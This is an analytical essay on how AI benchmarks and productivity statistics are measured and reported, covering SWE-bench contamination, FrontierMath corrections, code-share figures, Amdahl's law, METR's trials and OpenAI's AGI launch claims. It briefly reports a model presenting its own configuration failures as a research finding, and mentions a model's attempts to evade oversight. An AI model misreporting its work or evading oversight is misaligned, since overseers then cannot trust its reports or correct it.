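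A pass mark sets both how often the system must succeed and what counts as a success. Epoch AI changed the second part when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the same work passed by the contractor standard and failed by the employee one. Graded by hand against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

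Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, kept the pass mark at 80% and changed the tasks. Using scores on Epoch AI's index, he estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI had measured on its own employees' work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model from any company with OpenAI's models, and the ratio fell to 33 when Naam compared matched models. Some workplace tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. The remaining gap is still very large, and it fits METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

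### One correct answer or sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, applied a much stricter pass mark to much easier questions. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

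Each model answered each question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

and the score for a family is the product of that figure over its four questions. One wrong answer in six reduces a question's score to 5/15, or a third. A model that got 23 of the 24 answers in a family right would therefore score 96% by the usual measure and 33% by this one. Small differences between models become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. About 4 points of that came from a decision to count refusals as failures.

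Users can learn to avoid a consistent weakness, such as judging positions in a crowded picture, more easily than an occasional random failure. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those errors had been spread at random, it would have scored about 70% on the consistency measure. It scored 92.4% because it usually failed the same few questions every time. Averaged over all 18 models, consistent and random failures each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

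The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong at least once. The test therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and the 86% doesn't measure the models' reliability on easy questions in general. Six of the seven models on the final panel came from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have tilted the questions slightly in favour of OpenAI's newer models, which took the top two places.

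Four people tried one question from each family, and the researchers dropped any family whose question fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models were on a single try. Nobody tested whether a person could answer all four variants correctly. If people made errors independently at that rate, they would get all four right about 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The test is good evidence that frontier models still make elementary mistakes, especially with images, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models.

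### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source Python programs, and a fix counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and kept 500. It became the standard coding score in product announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

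Contamination had inflated the scores, because the bugs and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the release notes that had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark.

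Faulty tests, by contrast, had lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name that the instructions didn't give. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. The audit covered only these 138 problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If a model with no leaked knowledge failed all 82, it could score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

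Because the two errors push in opposite directions, nobody can say whether 80.9% overstated or understated skill. Scores near the ceiling are more suspect than lower ones because memory helps most on the last few problems. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of leakage.

### FrontierMath: who holds the questions, and which ones count

To prevent leaks, Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath private. But Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it didn't, unless Epoch AI scores models separately on the problems that OpenAI doesn't hold.

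In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, when no earlier model had passed 2%. After o3 was released in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a stronger internal harness, it may have used more computing power on each problem, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. ARC Prize had also found that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview.

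The 25% was probably what OpenAI could score using a lot of computing, and the 10% what a customer was getting. The 15-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the standard error is about 3 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and about 2 points for 10% on 290. Memorised answers would be an odd explanation too, because a model that remembered an answer wouldn't need extra computing to give it.

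Some FrontierMath problems contained errors, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts the share with small but critical errors at 42%, while *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (Miller, 2026) puts it at a third. On either figure, an expert-written test that many people treated as the gold standard had marked some correct answers wrong for a year and a half. The corrections raised every model's score but left the rankings broadly the same, so the old version was a fair guide to which model was better but understated how good they all were.

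Tier 4, the hardest set, shrank from 50 problems to 43. According to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best model scored 6.25% when the tier opened in July 2025. That equals 3 of the 48 private problems at the time. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or 40 of its 41 private problems. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, because at least one model had solved each problem.

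The corrections account for very little of that rise. Even if all seven missing problems had been unsolvable, o4-mini's 3 correct answers would have been about 7% of the smaller set. Knowing the sizes of the problem sets does help in interpreting small differences in score, since one problem in the smaller set is worth 2.4 points.

### Humanity's Last Exam in four sizes

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across more than 100 subjects, has kept its title while its contents have changed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it in January 2025 because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The first paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* has 2,700, and the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level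 academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), has 2,500. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000.

Some revisions make the test harder, and others make it fairer. The makers used models with web search to find questions that a quick search could answer, removed them, and replaced some with questions from a reserve pool. Systems that can search lose those easy points. Removing faulty questions raises scores that were too low because the key marked right answers as wrong.

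The best score in the first paper was about 9%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2. A month earlier Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, had measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*). These two scores aren't comparable, because the models, the questions and perhaps the tools differ. The rise from about 9% is real, but the low starting point exaggerates it. The makers had admitted a question only if the leading models of 2024 failed it, so the first scores were low by design.

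### When a new test moves the goal

There is a good case for replacing saturated tests. Once every leading model scores 97%, the remaining differences come from chance, faulty questions and leaked answers. Keeping the test would understate progress, because even a much better model could gain only three points.

One objection to replacing benchmarks is that test makers usually pick questions that current models fail, so a new benchmark opens with scores near zero however capable the models have become. A reader who follows only the newest test will keep seeing AI fail. Replacement also interrupts the data series, which makes trends harder to extrapolate, and it lets companies choose whichever test suits their latest model.

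*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* presents METR's method as an answer to the broken line, because hours of human work can put tests of very different difficulty on one scale. The answer is only partial, because METR still has to keep adding longer tasks, and estimates of how long people take become less reliable as tasks get longer.

FrontierMath's June revision is the clearest example of sound replacement. Epoch AI kept the kind of problem and the difficulty levels, published its reason for the change, and put new scores for existing models beside the old ones. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had already provided for such a change, allowing a revised version to settle the question only if it is of "comparable difficulty". OpenAI's change from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is also sound, though less clear-cut. OpenAI sells coding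 models, and it changed tests after progress on the old one had slowed. But it published its evidence, including leaks in its own models, and the new test still covers the same kind of work. HLE-Diamond is defensible as a cleaner exam, and becomes misleading only if someone shortens its name and sets its scores beside the old ones.

METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI, as well as longer tasks. A sceptic could see this as changing the standard just as models were becoming too capable for the old scale to measure. But METR had warned long before that its tasks were cleaner than real work, so it was testing a limitation it had already published. It also kept the old measure and reported continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check.

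Results on the new tasks also depend on the pass mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A chart that counted only useful designs would show zero for both years, despite this improvement.

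## A gain in one step and a gain in the whole job: code and research speed-ups

METR's time horizons describe what a model can do when it works alone. AI companies publish figures for how much of their own work AI now does, and readers often treat these as a measure of how much faster AI research is going. Most of these figures are about writing code, which is one step in making software and a smaller part of making a better model. A large gain in coding is like a high scientific gain in fusion, whereas a plant's engineering gain also depends on every other stage.

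Four measures are in use, and two of them often count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging.

| Measure | How people count it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI-written code divided by all new code, in characters, lines or pull requests | how much code there is, and whether anybody needed it |
| Code per engineer | new code divided by the number of engineers, compared with an earlier year | design, checking and repairs, and whether the code is any good |
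| Share of research led by AI | a rater decides whether a person or the AI led each piece of work | how much each piece mattered |
| Overall speed of research | the pace of progress compared with an earlier period, or with a guess at the pace without AI | the cause, which may be more chips or more staff |

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

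Both figures measure volume, and they are hard to reconcile if Claude's share is only about 90%. Each engineer would then be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as the average engineer contributed in 2024. An engineer who wrote the 2024 amount by hand would account for about 2% of the new total. So either Claude's share is nearer 98%, or the remainder includes code that nobody typed, such as the output of older automatic tools.

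Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had given lower figures in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude then wrote over 80% of merged code, and each engineer produced eight times as much as before. The Decoder reported that the 80% covered production code and that the share passed 90% with scripts and experiments included. If the October filing used the wider count, that would explain some of the jump from 8 to 45, because agents write a lot of throwaway scripts. An outsider can't tell how much of the jump is real growth.

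In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means led under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. That is a reason for caution, since Hong found in Epoch AI's tests that models preferred their own output to better human work. Rating who led a project is a different judgement from rating its quality, though, and a constant bias would have inflated the figures for both months. The rise is therefore better evidence than the level, provided Anthropic didn't change the rating model in between.

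The Next Web describes a more direct test of whether Claude can set the direction of research. Anthropic took difficult decision points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### What counts as AI-written

Google has published two figures for the share of its code that AI writes. In June 2024 its engineers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. They divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by those characters plus the ones that programmers typed. They left pasted text out of the total, which raised the share. Four months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI's role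 at Google surely didn't halve in those four months, so the two figures must have had different denominators.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. His total included old code as well as new, which lowers the share, and "software" could include code generators that predate AI. All these shares have surely risen since, but they are still counted differently.

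Other counts use whole pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests. That figure is a minimum, because many programmers leave no trace when they use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company where about 90% of pull requests carried the company's own "created by AI" label in April 2026. The label covers the whole request, however much of it a person rewrote.

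Anthropic and the software company both reported that AI wrote around 90% of their code. But lines of code changed per developer had grown about 2.2 times at the software company, while code per engineer had grown 45 times at Anthropic. We can infer very little from the share of AI-written code about how much more code people are producing, and nothing about how much more they are getting done.

### Amdahl's law

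In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out that speeding up part of a computation helps only as much as that part mattered. If a step takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose that coding is 30% of an engineer's work and becomes 45 times faster, the factor by which Anthropic's code per engineer grew. The remaining 70% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes $0.7+0.3/45\approx0.707$ of its original time, an overall speed-up of $S\approx1.4$. Instantaneous coding would raise this only to 1.43. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development, so the maximum speed-up from faster coding is between 1.33 and 1.54.

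Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of whatever has become faster. An engineer who can get a test program in two minutes will write tests that nobody would have bothered with before. The formula gives only the time saved on the old mix, so it understates the gain.

The opposite calculation overstates the gain. Suppose engineers keep spending 30% of their time on coding and produce 45 times as much code. Doing all of that work by hand would take $0.7+0.3\times45=14.2$ times as long, and a company might announce a 14-fold gain. But it would never have paid people to write that much code, so the extra code was worth less than the time it would have taken to write by hand. The real gain is somewhere between 1.4 and 14.2.

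Economists use a formula that covers the cases in between:

$$S=\left[(1-f)+f\,s^{\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is 0, the job needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, people keep dividing their time as they did before, and $S$ approaches $s^f$, or about 3.1 in the example. Above 1, the gain grows without limit as coding gets faster.

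Anthropic relies on a version of this reply in its June post. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people can spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest. By Amdahl's formula, a human share of 9% would cap the speed-up at 11 times, and a share of 1% would cap it at 100 times. Anthropic's estimate of its actual speed-up in August was below 2 times, so something else was still slowing the work. Likely causes are limited computing power for experiments and the time people need to check results.

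### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed staff a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person's first recorded use of AI tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Comparing heavy AI users with everyone else would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The company's gain by April 2026 was any of the following, depending on what one counts.

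| What is counted | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 |
| Merged pull requests per engineer (the official target) | 2.31 |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 |
| Gain within each developer from starting and continuing to use AI | 1.81 |
| The same gain, compared only with colleagues in the same month | 1.46 |
| Immediate jump when a developer starts using AI | 1.12 |

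The top row also reflects more people contributing code. The researchers treat 1.46 as their main estimate and place the true effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09. The gap between those figures is an increase that reached all developers at once in early 2026. It might have come from AI, for example through better models or automatic reviewers, or from something else, and the researchers can't tell which from the records. Two other statistical methods gave smaller gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain was not statistically significant and both methods understate an effect that grows with use.

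When a company announces a target, employees may find ways to hit the number without doing more. He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if employees had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

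Code review was a bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mostly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Part of the doubling therefore came from skipping human review, which a count of merged pull requests would not show. Skipping it may have been sensible, since the company reverted no larger a share of changes than before. But reverts are a crude measure that misses code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

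*Comprehension Audits* reports a similar pattern in public code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without AI traces, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with them. Among the contributors with the most automated output, it fell below 30%, from an already low 50% or so before agents arrived.

### From commits to releases

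A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Commits, the small saved changes that programmers make as they work, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone.

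For the later stages, MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports a steeper drop in the gains, from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases. LeadDev's figures probably refer to one kind of tool instead of the cumulative effect of all three. Either way, "AI nearly triples coding output" and "AI raises software releases by less than a third" are both fair descriptions of the same developers.

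Amdahl's law can reproduce the pattern if commits measure coding speed and coding is about 36% of the job, a share close to the top of Dubach's range. A 2.8-fold gain in coding then produces 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by weak links, the human steps such as review and integration that delay everything after them. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. If the same value applied to coding and the rest of an engineer's job, the 45-fold example above would give an overall gain of 1.6-fold, instead of 1.4-fold under Amdahl's law. So people do shift their time towards the work that AI speeds up, but in this data the shift doesn't help much.

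Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than the release figures. Users have limited time, so better apps could replace worse ones without anyone spending more time on apps. Releases also take time, and an agent adopted in early 2026 may have contributed to products that come out in 2027.

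### METR's trials with developers

Both of these studies observed people who had chosen to use AI. METR has tried to avoid that problem with randomised trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

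That result became one of the most quoted arguments against AI coding tools, but METR no longer considers it current. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR called the data an unreliable guide to the real effect.

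The trial became hard to run because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. The tasks AI would speed up most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably lower bounds.

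*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the data. The average speed-up was 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would benefit greatly from AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most. That fits METR's explanation, but the analysis can't show how large the gain would have been on tasks that nobody submitted.

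Counting those missing tasks at face value would repeat the 14-fold mistake. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that developer would never have spent 20 hours on such a task, AI has added something worth less than 20 hours. Some developers told METR that they now choose different tasks to suit AI's strengths, and METR similarly notes that the time saved on a task may not equal the value gained. Developers who run several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

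METR plans to try shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and other sources of data. Participants in the second trial used tools from late 2025, at least a year behind the current ones, so neither trial is good evidence of what AI does for programmers now.

### Is research going twice as fast?

METR has also tried to measure the whole job at one company, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it managed from March 2024 to October 2025.

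Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on a version of Epoch AI's benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because earlier Anthropic models had scored lower than they should have, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

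METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. How far it extends to messier work is uncertain. Readers can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep useful information from competitors.

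Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened the finding to say that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is close but leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, the wide range and the fact that METR measured benchmark progress. A reader could easily conclude that everyone at Anthropic gets twice as much done.

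Anthropic's own statements use a different baseline, the speed its research would have without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in its August risk report, the company didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the confidential version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a figure that close to 2 offered little reassurance, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

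In June, the median respondent in a survey of 130 research staff at Anthropic reported producing about four times as much output, according to The Next Web. METR's first trial gives some reason to distrust such self-reports. By Amdahl's law, if coding was eight times faster, as the code per engineer then suggested, a fourfold gain overall would require coding to have been about 86% of the job before the speed-up.

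A company could truthfully say that its engineers produce 45 times as much code, that its researchers feel four times as productive and that its models are improving about twice as fast. The last figure is closest to what people mean by the speed of AI research. It is also the least certain, because it depends on one index and a short stretch of data.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most jobs consist largely of work that is harder to count than code or benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work in October and again in November, and no model met the employee standard in either round. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace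 and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the items on the checklist for a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to doing the job. The items they met may have been the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, set the text limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who accepted the code without checking the interpretation would have published a mistake.

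All of these outputs would have needed revision if a colleague had submitted them, but a draft that scores 65% still has some value. It saves time only if finding and fixing its faults is quicker than starting afresh, which the checklist score doesn't measure. The test also allows one attempt with no help, whereas people at Anthropic and at the company that He and colleagues studied steer the model and send work back. The test measures whether AI can replace a worker on a task, so it understates how much AI can speed that worker up.

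The scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.2's score in the November round works out to 82%, which is a gain of 17 points over Fable 5.1 in about a month if Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading the same. Epoch AI had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Dropping mastered tasks has the same effect as building a new benchmark from questions that models fail, so "no model met the standard on any task" could stay true for some time while AI takes over more of the job.

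## Announcing AGI and reporting it

GPT-6 Astra tied for first in Epoch AI's October test but did not meet the employee standard on any task. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that the same model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of a human mind. These two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because AGI has no agreed definition and so no agreed threshold for a model to meet.

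### From OpenAI's post to the headlines

OpenAI made the AGI claim at a press briefing on 3 September 2026, not in its launch post. The post announced "a new generation of intelligence" and gave Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening section. A footnote below the results tables disclosed that this run used a harness with two changed settings, but omitted Astra's 62.7% score in the Standard harness. The table put the 99.9% beside the Standard scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

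OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In its own report that day, ARC Prize published both scores and wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have a narrow format with fixed rules and goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, according to TNW, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

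Brockman also hedged at the briefing. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by M.G. Siegler in his newsletter, Spyglass. He then closed with an unhedged "Welcome to the AGI era".

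Axios and VentureBeat both published at 2 p.m. with that line in their headlines. Axios attributed it to OpenAI, although its article explained that Brockman was giving his personal belief and leaving users to decide. The title in the page's code was milder, with OpenAI saying that Astra "may represent AGI". At VentureBeat, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, kept a hedge but attributed Brockman's opinion to the company, writing that according to OpenAI, Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI.

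Other outlets attributed the claim to Brockman but dropped his hedge. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) includes the hedge further down, in a quote from the Washington Post: "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". But his next words were "I think we're there", so the headline is a fair summary of his own view. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* is similar. TechSpot's opening sentence announced that the era had arrived, then attributed the belief to Brockman. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, calls it a potential step toward AGI* (2026) instead understated his claim. Android Authority was the most exact, reporting that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI but that its president personally thought it was there.

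None of these outlets invented the claim, but their reports were least accurate about whose opinion it was. OpenAI is largely responsible for that, because few readers will separate a president's personal view from his company's official one when he speaks at its own launch. Having him make the claim also let OpenAI get the headline without having to defend a definition of AGI.

The harness, by contrast, was easy to miss from the start, because OpenAI had put it in a footnote. TNW later acknowledged leaving it out of both its launch coverage and a follow-up story, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026), which was about a different caveat, Astra's attempts to evade oversight. Fortune clarified its story the next day and gave both scores, but it put the Standard score at 66%, a figure ARC Prize's François Chollet had used in a post, instead of the published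 62.7%. That error is small compared with the 37-point difference that the clarification disclosed. Axios avoided the problem by leaving the score out.

### Scores that changed on launch day

The figures given to reporters also changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an embargoed draft of the post listed 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. That matches ARC Prize's run at maximum reasoning effort, but OpenAI's stated rule was to report the best score at any effort. The final figure was therefore the best of six runs, though the choice makes little difference at scores this high. Forlini gives the final figure as 99.99%, and TNW repeats it, but ARC Prize's own table has 99.9%.

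OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it for reasons it said it couldn't disclose, and put it back up. Forlini compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in an internal test that contained made-up claims, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That set has 41 problems, so the scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and the ten-point drop that made Astra look further ahead was a difference of four problems.

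Not every edit favoured Astra. Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told Forlini it was considering restoring the lower figure because customers can't buy the reasoning level behind the higher one. TNW found that two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark also went up.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more critical. They called re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing", and complained that OpenAI's documentation of the hallucination test didn't give the number of questions.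 The reversals suggest haste more than deception, since a company trying to mislead would have left the better numbers in place. But without the number of questions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

### What each definition of AGI counts

A year before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). Current definitions of AGI measure quite different things.

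| Definition | What it counts | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's | how efficiently a system learns new skills | makers of new tests, and companies whose models learn quickly |
| OpenAI's charter | performance at paid work | OpenAI, because nobody has fixed how to count "most" work |
| Microsoft agreement, profit term | money earned by OpenAI's systems | Microsoft, whose access would last longer |
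| Microsoft agreement, 2025 | the verdict of an expert panel | Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone |
| Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" | the mental tasks that people can typically do | anyone who expects AGI soon |
| Demis Hassabis's test | inventing a major scientific theory | laboratories that are strong in science, and anyone who thinks AGI is still some way off |

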